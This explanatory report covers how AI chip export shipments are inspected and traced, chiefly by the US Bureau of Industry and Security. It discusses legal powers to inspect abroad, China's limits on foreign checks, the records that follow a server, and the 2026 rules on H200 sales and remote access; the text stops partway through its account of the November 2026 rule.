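# Inspection of AI chip shipments: how it is designed and enforced, and the incidents it causes

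## AI chip transfers and what an inspection can establish

An inspection of an AI chip shipment checks whether controlled computing hardware went where its seller said it would, and whether it is still there. An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 or B300. Most of these chips cross borders inside AI servers, which usually hold eight each. The United States has the most developed inspection regime, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Some countries on the route to China, including Malaysia, have added their own checks.

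The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. BIS described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo put the aim more broadly when the Biden administration announced a much wider licensing rule in January 2025, saying it would help keep the most advanced AI from foreign adversaries. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and argued that it would stifle competition and squander an American lead without making the country safer.

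Nvidia profits from these sales, which is a reason to give its view less weight. Still, the next administration never enforced that rule, and in January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case. BIS (2026) quoted Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler's reason, that such sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The evidence from China partly supports both sides. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, describes computing power as scarce there, but also describes Chinese firms responding to the restrictions with their own innovations. Inspections can't settle that argument. But if many chips get past a control, it keeps the drawbacks its critics complain of and loses much of the scarcity its supporters want, so both sides have some reason to ask where the chips are.

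### Exports, licences and diversion

Sending a server from California to Singapore is an export. If the buyer in Singapore sends it on to Malaysia, that is a re-export, and if a Malaysian company then sells it to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. The word "transfer" alone covers all three. A licence is the government's permission for a transfer, and whether a seller needs one depends on the chip, the destination and the recipient. US export law still applies after the first foreign sale, so a reseller in Kuala Lumpur can break it without entering the United States. The official US phrase for this is "the law follows the goods", quoted in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study of checks that governments and companies could introduce within about a year.

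The end user is the organisation that finally holds and runs the server, as opposed to the distributors, resellers and shippers who handle it on the way. Diversion is the movement of controlled hardware to a place, user or use that the government did not authorise.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, used public records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts. At that price, about $30,000 a chip, an average diverted shipment would hold about nine chips, or roughly one server. This estimate is crude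 because models and prices vary, but it suggests that an inspector is often looking for a single crate. C4ADS thinks its figures are almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that the available documents mention explicitly.

### The route of one server

One example is a server with eight H200s, built in California for a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Nvidia designs the chip, a foundry fabricates it, and a packaging company may assemble and test it. No server exists to inspect at this stage, but BIS already requires foundries to report every quarter on certain chip designers they serve. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that in January 2025 BIS also widened the duties of foundries and packaging companies to examine their customers.

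A server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo then mounts the chips in a chassis. The finished server can go straight to the data centre's operator, or to a distributor, who usually passes it to a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) and describe the resellers as a diffuse network of smaller firms around the world. Someone could open the crate and read the serial numbers in any of these companies' warehouses. But responsibility weakens with each sale. Nvidia and the server builder are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the goods. BIS reads that word broadly. A seller must ask questions when an order shows warning signs, and it cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the answers.

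The server then goes to the freight forwarder, the firm that arranges the transport. The forwarder takes custody, though ownership may not change. Before the server leaves the United States, the exporter or the forwarder electronically files the details of the shipment, which BIS, the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection can read. An air waybill describing the contents and the parties accompanies the crate. American customs officers can hold the crate at the departure airport. If the flight lands in Singapore, an airport handler takes custody of the crate, which is now under Singapore's jurisdiction, and Singapore's officers decide whether to open it.

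Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, reported in July 2025 that Malaysia would require its own permits for all high-performance AI chips of US origin entering or leaving its territory. After a server enters the country, the data centre logs it in and installs it. The server may then stay in one rack for years, so the data centre is the easiest place to find it and the only place to see it running.

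The operator may also sell the chip later, and the new chain of buyers may include no American company. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips through foreign buyers may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to company records and perhaps visits abroad. They would therefore use shipping documents only to confirm that US companies and their overseas subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

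### Location, user and use

An inspector who finds the server in Johor has established where it is. Who holds it and what it is being used for each require separate evidence.

Inspectors can locate a chip from physical evidence, such as serial numbers on a rack or a signal from the chip itself. To identify its holder, they need company registers and ownership records, because a firm with a Malaysian name and address may have a Chinese parent. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS guidance of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that the licence requirement covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever those subsidiaries operate. Two identical servers in adjoining halls in Johor can therefore have different legal positions if an American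 company holds one and a Chinese subsidiary holds the other.

Doubts about who holds the chips can involve far more hardware than the shipments C4ADS traced. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS reports that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. That is more than 300 times the value of the 50 diverted shipments, though nobody has shown that most of Megaspeed's imports were diverted. US and Singapore authorities are investigating alleged diversion by the company, and on 24 November 2026 the United States put it and six related entities on its trade blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

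Use is the hardest of the three to check, because a company can use a chip without ever possessing it. With remote access, a customer rents computing power in someone else's data centre and uses it over the internet. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

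Suppose an operator in Johor with no Chinese owners lawfully bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 and rented them to an AI company in Hangzhou. An inspector who checked every serial number and read the ownership papers would correctly find no chips missing and nothing wrong with the ownership, even though the chips were training a Chinese company's model.

Alibaba and ByteDance, for example, have trained their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia on capacity leased from non-Chinese operators, within the letter of US rules, according to a Financial Times report cited by TechSpot. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that such companies seem to have relied mainly on remote access in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that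 about 24% of China's computing power would come from data centres abroad by the end of 2026. The figure is a rough estimate, as the institute says this computing power is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely disclose who their customers are or how much each one uses.

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence where a data centre gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 H100s can supply. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes the H100 conversion from TechCrunch. The operator with 1,000 chips would now need a licence to keep serving its customer, while one that rented out 500 would fall below the threshold. In both cases, an inspector could not tell who was using the chips by counting them.

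What would reveal it is the operator's own books. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the computing work that a cloud provider supplies to each customer, which the provider would calculate from its allocation logs and billing records:

computing work = peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak in use × seconds × number of chips

If each of the 1,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), the customer has received about 10^24 operations. This total doesn't show what the chips were used for, since a language model and a climate simulation can require the same number of operations. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing. An auditor can also compare a customer's declared purpose with its known line of business,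 but a front company with a plausible business would pass.

The two researchers rated ten possible checks. They rated three as highly effective, all of which verify location, and gave no check on the user or the use more than a medium rating. These ratings are their own judgments and are not based on tests. If the ratings are roughly right, inspectors are best equipped to establish where chips are, which matters least once a Chinese company can rent chips it is not allowed to buy.

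### Four kinds of check

| Check | Who performs it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | BIS officers abroad; the exporter's compliance staff | Whether the buyer is genuine and its stated purpose plausible | Whatever happens after delivery |
| On cargo in transit | Customs officers of the exporting, transit or importing state | Whether the crate matches its papers | Who will finally run the server |
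| At the end user's site | BIS officers; perhaps private auditors in future | Whether the chips are present and working | Remote customers; removal after the visit |
| From a distance | Chip makers, exporters and end users, at BIS's request; BIS or auditors by video | Roughly where a running chip is | Chips that are switched off; who is renting them |

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. A pre-licence check, made before the goods ship, tests whether the stated end user exists and is suitable. A post-shipment verification, made after delivery, tests whether the goods are present and in authorised use. BIS officials posted abroad, called export control officers, carry out both. Exporters also make their own inquiries before a sale, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as mostly collecting documents. For H200 sales to China, the exporter must now also confirm that no banned user will gain access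 to the chips, even remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

A site visit abroad requires the host state's consent and enough inspectors. Malaysia alone had 55 working data centres in November 2026 and had approved 117 projects in all, according to trade ministry figures in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has begun to hire more overseas officers with a $44 million budget increase for 2026. Avellar and Grunewald propose adding private auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet. Inspectors can still be deceived during a visit. US prosecutors allege that men linked to Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers bearing serial-number stickers.

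Remote checks avoid the travel. An auditor can direct the data centre's staff around the building by live video, or a trusted server at a known location can send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software based on this principle. The timing method works only when the chip is powered on and connected to a network, so it cannot locate chips while they are in warehouses or on aircraft, when the most people handle them.

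## Obtaining the legal right to inspect

A BIS officer who wants to read the serial numbers on H200 chips needs a legal right to enter the building where they are. American law provides that right in the United States, but in Johor the officer needs the consent of both the company that runs the data centre and the Malaysian government.

### Search powers in the United States

The main inspection powers come from section 758.7 of the US export regulations, which *Authorities of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Office of Export Enforcement* sets out in full. Enforcement officers may inspect, search and detain any controlled goods that have been or are about to be exported, whether at a border, in a warehouse or on a freight forwarder's premises. They can keep a crate off an aircraft, hold the aircraft, question anyone involved and demand invoices, packing lists and correspondence. To seize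 the goods, they need probable cause to believe the law allows the government to confiscate them.

The US Constitution usually requires officers to get a warrant before searching private premises, unless the owner agrees to the search. Border searches are an exception, so officers can open a crate more easily at the departure airport than in a reseller's warehouse inland. If the reseller refuses a search, BIS can ask a judge for a warrant. According to BIS, its special agents are sworn federal officers who may carry firearms, make arrests and conduct the search themselves.

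### Why those powers stop at the border

Section 758.7 also allows inspections "at any location inside or outside of the United States", which, read alone, would include the data centre in Johor. But the same section requires BIS to act within all applicable laws, and international law separates a state's power to make rules about conduct abroad from its power to enforce them there. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the 1927 *Lotus* case that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. In practice, this usually requires the other state's consent.

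American export rules still apply to chips after they leave the United States, even in a sale between two Malaysian companies, but American officers can't force their way into either company's building. The rules on records also cover foreign buyers and end users, so BIS can demand shipping papers from an operator in Johor, but American officers can't go there and seize them.

The United States can punish a refusal or a violation from a distance. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, while criminal cases require the Justice Department to indict a suspect and another country to hand that person over. BIS can also refuse future licences or put the company on a trade blacklist. These threats work best on a company that expects to buy American chips again, and less well on a shell company set up for a single purchase, which has much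 less to lose.

### Promises from the buyer

BIS can obtain a promise of access before the goods leave by making it a condition of the export licence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied this practice for chipmaking equipment sold to China. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) lists 1,466 licences that the Commerce Department approved between fiscal years 2002 and 2007. Of these, 903 (62%) had a condition requiring the department to check the goods after delivery.

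That is about 150 promised checks a year in one industry and one country. GAO found that actual checks on this equipment in China remained limited, though the department did not allow it to publish the number. A condition of this kind requires BIS to visit and gives the buyer notice, but it does not provide inspectors or bind the buyer's government.

Another weakness of an ordinary licence is that the American exporter holds it and has to pass the conditions on to a foreign buyer who has made no direct promise to the US government. The validated end-user programme, which the Commerce Department introduced in 2007, fixed this. It let approved Chinese companies receive some controlled goods without a separate licence for each order. In return, each company had to certify that it would use the goods only at approved sites and for civilian purposes, and agree to visits by American officials.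 Avellar and Grunewald describe a newer version for data centres, whose operators must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

A sales contract can give the exporter its own right to inspect. Suppose the company that built the Johor servers sold them on terms that let its staff enter the hall twice a year and read the serial numbers. If the operator turned the staff away, the builder could sue, stop its technical support or decline the next order. It could not enter by force, however, and the operator might move the servers before a lawsuit ended. The clause also binds only the companies that agreed to it, so if the operator resold the servers, the builder would have no right to enter the new owner's hall unless the resale contract contained the same clause. BIS could reduce this problem by requiring, as a condition of the export licence, that the original contract and every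 resale contract include the clause.

### Permission from the host state

An inspector can enter a site with the operator's agreement, but the host government may still object to a foreign official investigating on its territory. BIS therefore usually deals with both the operator and the government. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure. A BIS specialist in the United States selects a shipment and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The visiting officer then arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government.

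Most governments seem to allow end-use checks. BIS made more than 1,100 of them in over 50 countries in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). But a check can be inconclusive even when the government permits it. Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, BIS rated 94, or about one in seven, as "unverified". BIS gives this rating when a company refuses to cooperate or restricts access, but also when the officer cannot find the company or the goods, so the total does not show how often officers were refused entry.

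The host state's own officers have a stronger right to inspect than American officers do. In Malaysia, customs officers can open a crate under Malaysian law, and police can search a data centre if a Malaysian court or statute allows it. Neither needs American permission. The permits that Malaysia announced in 2025 for US-made AI chips give its officers their own reason to ask where a server is going. On a joint visit, the Malaysian officer could provide the legal power to enter, and the American officer could supply the list of serial numbers.

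A country can rely on the host country's legal powers to inspect chips only if the suspected conduct also breaks the host's law. A sale that violates US export rules may be legal in the country where it happens, unless the seller also lied on a customs form or lacked a local permit. The host must also be willing to use its powers for another country's benefit. Singapore, for example, has offered to facilitate US checks, while other governments might prefer to investigate alone and keep the results to themselves.

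A treaty could settle these questions in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliges its members to admit international inspectors to certain chemical plants. No treaty does the same for AI chips, so each American visit depends on an informal arrangement or on the host's agreement at the time.

### The arrangement with China

The right to inspect is hardest to obtain in China, where the government insists on approving each visit. This has mattered more for AI chips since January 2026, when the United States agreed to consider H200 sales to China. A licence for those chips could require an inspection there, but the inspection would still need the Chinese government's approval.

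Before 2004, China restricted the number and scope of American checks. In April 2004, US Under Secretary of Commerce Kenneth Juster and China's Vice Minister of Commerce exchanged letters setting out an "End-Use Visit Understanding". Juster told Congress that the understanding followed many years of negotiation, according to the US government news service USINFO (2004). That October, he said that visits were running on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversion (USINFO, 2004).

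The text is classified, so outsiders cannot check how much notice it requires or who must accompany the American officers, but other documents describe its main features. The Commerce Department requests a visit, and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) decides whether to approve it. For certain licensed goods, the importer must first obtain an End-User Statement from MOFCOM. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* still lists this rule, which in 2008 covered certain goods worth more than $50,000. According to GAO, the statements were meant to make later checks easier. They also involve the ministry in the sale before the goods leave the United States.

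In China, the visit must take place within 180 days of shipment. In other countries, American officers have up to five years and more freedom to choose when to visit. The House Foreign Affairs Committee described these terms in a 2023 report, summarised in the law firm Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*. The committee wanted the Commerce Department to renegotiate the terms or restrict exports further. The short window is a serious weakness for AI servers, because a Chinese buyer could keep a server in its approved rack for six months, pass an inspection and move the server in the seventh month, with several years of useful life left.

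The two governments soon disagreed about what the understanding covered. In April 2006 both ministries still described its full implementation as essential to high-technology trade (BIS, 2006). But in January 2007 the US Commerce Department's inspector general reported, in a joint review with the inspectors general of five other US agencies, that end-use checks in China and Hong Kong needed to improve (Offices of Inspector General, 2007). The Commerce Department then launched the validated end-user programme without first agreeing with China how visits to participating companies would work.

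In October 2007, MOFCOM announced that Chinese organisations could not host foreign governments for export control interviews or investigations without its permission. The approved companies had promised to admit American officials, but now needed MOFCOM's permission to do so. A senior MOFCOM official told GAO in March 2008 that visits should follow either the 2004 understanding or a new agreement. The Commerce Department asked for one visit under the 2004 understanding, but the two ministries postponed it while they negotiated. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until they had settled the matter. The Commerce Department disagreed, arguing that the 2004 understanding already covered all its inspections there.

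China later stopped allowing checks for a time. Axelrod (2023), the BIS official then in charge of enforcement, told Congress that before October 2022 China had not allowed one in more than two years. BIS responded with a new policy for all countries. If a government did not enable a check on a company within 60 days of a request, BIS could put the company on its Unverified List, and after another 60 days without a check, move it to the more severe Entity List. In the year after it announced the policy, BIS completed more than 130 checks in China.

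Axelrod credited the policy for the change. The pandemic is another possible explanation, since the two years without checks overlapped with China's strict travel controls. But the improvement seems to have begun before those controls ended. In early December 2022, when China was only starting to lift them, BIS head Alan Estevez said MOFCOM had become "more forthcoming", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* (2022). The timing supports Axelrod's account, though the two causes are hard to separate. Estevez also warned that Chinese attitudes had improved before and that the real test was how long the change would last.

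Axelrod was still praising Chinese cooperation in September 2024, nearly two years after the improvement began, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). Figures in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) are consistent with this. BIS selected 62 shipments to China and Hong Kong combined for a visit after delivery in the 2022 fiscal year, then 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024, though some of these visits never took place. The inspector general found 23 checks over five years that nobody had carried out, and blamed poor oversight at BIS.

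### Chinese limits on cooperation

The inspector general's count ends in September 2024, and Chinese law has since become more restrictive of foreign investigations. China's Data Security Law of 2021 already prohibited organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. The ban could cover the inventory logs and customer records that an inspector needs. The same year, MOFCOM issued rules allowing it to forbid compliance with certain foreign measures. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* explains that those rules were aimed mainly at measures that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries.

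A decree of 13 April 2026 goes further, covering what China considers improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, meaning unjustified attempts by another state to apply its law beyond its borders. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* notes that this can include individual enforcement actions as well as laws. Under the decree, translated in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), officials must consider whether a measure breaks international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens. No organisation or individual may carry out or assist an improper measure. A Chinese company that has no choice but to comply can apply for an exemption, and must explain why it needs one and how far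 it would cooperate.

Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes this decree, and another that China issued six days earlier, as an expansion of tools developed since 2020 rather than a new legal idea. MOFCOM used one such tool after the decree, issuing its first blocking order against US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

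Chinese authorities would be unlikely to act against a visit that China's Ministry of Commerce has approved. A company faces more risk if it cooperates without approval, perhaps by showing its server hall to an American auditor over live video. It may break Chinese law by agreeing to such an inspection, but it may lose access to American chips if it refuses. Remote inspection can therefore remove the need for a travel visa but may still require Chinese consent.

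### Boarding ships

On the high seas, a merchant ship is under the authority of the state whose flag it flies. If a Greek company owns a container ship registered in Liberia, and the ship is carrying servers from Singapore to Hong Kong, an American warship would ordinarily need Liberia's consent to board it, regardless of the chips' country of origin. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows boarding without consent in a few cases, such as suspected piracy or a ship that has no nationality, but not for suspected smuggling of computer hardware.

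The United States has faster ways to obtain consent. It treats the ship's captain's agreement as sufficient for a visit, though some other states do not. It also has agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries with large shipping registers that speed up requests to board. Those agreements cover weapons of mass destruction, their means of delivery and related materials, so an AI server would qualify only if it were linked to such weapons. The UN Security Council can also authorise boardings, as it has done to enforce the arms embargo on Libya, but China could veto a resolution on chips bound for its ports.

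Once a ship enters port, the port state's customs officers can search its cargo under their own law, without asking the flag state. A ship passing through a country's territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, has more protection because foreign ships have a right of innocent passage. It is usually simpler to wait until a suspicious container reaches the next port and ask that country's customs service to act. An American officer in that port would still need the host country's permission to inspect the cargo. Aircraft are easier to inspect because they have to land, and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation gives the authorities at the airport a right to search them.

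### Who should make the inspection

Avellar and Grunewald consider three possible inspectors: a BIS officer, the exporter's own staff, and a private auditor accredited by BIS. Outside the United States, none of them can force entry. The officer has the most authority because BIS can respond to a refusal by restricting the company's access to many American suppliers at once. An exporter can withhold only its own products, and an auditor can do little except report the refusal.

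The main argument for private auditors is cost. BIS has few officers for the number of chips abroad, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the agency in 2027 would fully close the gap. If exporters or buyers paid the auditors, the number of inspections could grow with sales instead of with the BIS budget. Using the exporter's staff may be cheaper still, because an engineer who is already at the data center to repair a server can read the serial numbers on the rest of the rack.

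But the engineer's employer wants to sell to the same customer again. Its legal liability for diversion also depends on what it knows, which gives it a reason not to look too closely, and a deliberately incomplete inspection is hard to distinguish from a careless one. A private auditor has a similar but weaker conflict of interest if the exporter chooses and pays the firm. BIS could reduce that conflict by assigning the auditors itself and repeating a sample of their visits.

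An auditor would also need a reliable list of what should be in the building. The export filings are available to BIS but not to the public, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest a secure system that would let auditors consult them. Without one, an auditor might have to check the servers against a list written by the company under inspection. The filings also record total shipments rather than what is on site today, and current rules do not generally require companies to keep inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend the logging requirement beyond the data centres already subject to it.

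Host governments may accept a private auditor more readily than a foreign official, though the difference could be small if the auditor works to American standards and reports to BIS. Malaysia might be more comfortable with a firm that it had also accredited and that gave both governments the same report. Being private gives an auditor little protection in China. The 2007 announcement concerned visits by foreign governments, but the 2026 decree applies to any organisation or individual who helps carry out an improper foreign measure.

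Auditors therefore seem best suited to routine visits in countries that already cooperate, which would free BIS officers for suspicious cases. Using auditors does little to solve the problem of a government that does not want the inspection.

| Place | Inspector | Legal basis | If someone refuses entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse or data centre in the United States | BIS special agent | Section 758.7, with the owner's consent or a warrant | The agent can obtain a warrant and enter by force |
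| US port or airport | BIS or customs officer | Section 758.7 and border search powers | The officer can hold and open the crate |
| Data centre in a cooperating country | BIS export control officer | Consent of the operator and the host state, often after a licence condition | The officer stays out; BIS rates the check unverified and may penalise the company |
| Data centre in a cooperating country | Host state's police or customs | The host's own law | Officers can compel entry where that law allows |
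| Data centre in a cooperating country | Exporter's staff or accredited auditor | Contract, possibly required by a licence | The exporter can sue or stop supplying; the auditor can report the refusal |
| Data centre in mainland China | BIS export control officer | MOFCOM's approval under the 2004 understanding | BIS may list the company after 60 days, and more severely after 120 |
| Ship in a foreign port | Port state's customs | The port state's own law | Customs can search or detain the cargo |
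| Ship on the high seas | Foreign navy or coast guard | Flag state's consent, or a narrow exception | The ship sails on, and the inspecting state can ask the next port to act |

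## Making shipments traceable before they leave

An inspector who counts 64 H200s in a Johor data centre needs an earlier record of how many should be there, and ideally which ones, to tell whether any are missing. Several companies and agencies create records as a server travels from its builder to the data centre, but each does so for its own purposes, such as collecting payment or settling who is liable for damage, so investigators have to piece the trail together afterwards.

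### What each record proves

Suppose a reseller buys ten servers in California, each holding eight H200s, and says all ten are going to one operator in Johor. It delivers eight of the servers and sends the other two on to Hong Kong.

The first record of a shipment is the export licence, if the sale needs one. It names the parties, the goods, the quantity and the stated use, and it proves that the US government approved a sale on those terms. But the sale may never have taken place, or the exporter may have shipped fewer servers than the licence allows. An inspector who treated the licensed quantity as the delivered quantity could therefore report chips as missing that were never shipped. Until November 2026, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could in practice buy H200s without a licence, so this record often did not exist.

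The electronic export filing gives the quantity, value, parties and destination of an actual shipment. But the exporter does not have to list the servers' serial numbers, although US rules do require a vehicle identification number for a used car. The filing also covers only goods leaving the United States, so there is no American filing if a factory in Taiwan ships the same server straight to Malaysia.

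The invoice shows who agreed to pay whom and for what, but it is a poor guide to location because the company that pays for a server may never receive it. Nvidia attributed 22% of its worldwide revenue from chip sales to Singapore, yet only about 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go directly to their final destinations without entering the country. This is a normal way to do business, but an investigator who started from the invoices would look in the wrong country for most of the hardware.

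An air waybill, or a bill of lading for sea freight, is the carrier's receipt. It proves that the carrier accepted a certain number of packages, of a certain weight, for a certain destination. The shipper supplies the description of the contents, and the airline does not normally open the crate to check it. When forwarders combine several customers' goods into one consignment, the airline's waybill may name only a forwarder at each end, and an investigator needs the forwarder's separate waybills to find the real sender and recipient.

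A warehouse receipt proves that a warehouse took in certain packages on a certain date, which helps establish who had custody when something went missing. But warehouse staff usually count sealed boxes without checking what is inside. If someone repacks two servers under a new description, the release papers may list a different product, and they don't have to mention the original crates.

The serial-number inventory is the only one of these records that identifies individual machines. A good inventory lists the chips as well as the server, since a thief could remove eight H200s and leave the chassis in the rack with its serial number. The inventory fails if the operator falsifies it, or if someone copies the labels, as US prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case.

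In the reseller's scheme, the licence, export filing and invoice would all show ten servers for Johor. A waybill from Malaysia to Hong Kong might show two crates of "computer parts". The operator's inventory would list eight servers, all genuine. Each company's own papers could be in order, and an investigator would find the two missing servers only by comparing records from several companies in at least two countries.

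### The missing inventory

US rules generally require companies to keep their export records for five years. These are records of past transactions, however, and most companies have no duty to keep a current inventory as well. Without one, an inspector has to work out what should be there:

chips expected on site = chips delivered − chips resold − chips moved elsewhere − chips returned or scrapped + replacements received

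Suppose the Johor operator received 80 chips, moved 16 to another of its sites, and returned four faulty ones to the manufacturer in exchange for new ones. An inspector with only the delivery records would find 60 of the 80 expected serial numbers, plus four that weren't in the records. The operator would have done nothing wrong, but a smuggler could give the same explanations, so the inspector would need to trace the 20 missing chips to tell the two cases apart.

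A chip registry would keep a current record of who holds each chip and where. A government, or a body it appointed, would open an entry with the chip's serial number when the chip left the factory, and update the entry at each sale. If both the buyer and the seller had to report the sale, a false report by one would usually conflict with the other's.

Some proposals would require holders to notify BIS before reselling a chip or moving it to another site. Advance notice is more useful than a report afterwards because BIS could object, or send someone to inspect the chips, while they were still in place. It also burdens the holder more, since a cloud company that wants to shift servers between buildings to meet demand would have to wait for an answer, unless the rule let the move go ahead after a fixed number of days.

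Smugglers will not notify anyone, but the registry would still show the last holder who did report, and that company would have to explain where its chips went. Investigators would start there instead of working forward from the factory through every reseller. Honest companies would also have a reason to report their sales promptly, since they would otherwise stay responsible for chips they no longer had.

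I find two other difficulties more serious.

A registry that began in 2027 would miss the chips already abroad unless their holders registered them, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to do so. It would also reveal how much computing power each company had and where, which competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services would like to know. Avellar and Grunewald also make a narrower suggestion, that BIS require more operators to keep inventory logs. This would avoid a central database, but the company under inspection would write the list.

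### The January 2026 conditions for sales to China

The rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China added a check before the chips leave. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), case-by-case review is available only for chips that fall below two limits. One is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The other is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP measures computing power by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 manages about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

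TPP of one H200 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, only just qualifies. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not.

An independent laboratory must review every shipment before export. It must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale apart from its fee. It can test a representative sample that it chooses, and it certifies that the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds do not exceed what the exporter declared. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and an exporter using that laboratory must then find another before its applications can return to case-by-case review.

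The new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse re-exports to China, including shipments from a third country, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through America first. This creates an American export filing and gives American customs officers a chance to open the crate. But the laboratory's certificate covers what the chips can do, and the conditions do not require it to include their serial numbers. The laboratory already has the chips and could list the numbers with little extra work. Without them, an inspector in China could use the certificate to confirm that the shipment contained H200s, but not to check whether the H200s being inspected came from that shipment.

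The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site and how the buyer screens its own customers. It must also list intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies have their headquarters there. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the model) to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

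The exporter also certifies that the sales will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. For each chip model, the total computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total that American customers have received. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, for example, the limit would be 200,000.

Much of this information can come only from the Chinese buyer. The exporter therefore certifies facts it can't easily check, which may be part of what the law firm ArentFox Schiff means by "certification risk" in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It can check American sales figures more easily than conditions in the buyer's server hall.

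### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is broader and deals mainly with countries other than China. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while the bureau collects comments. It refers to "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence", but the hardware is the same.

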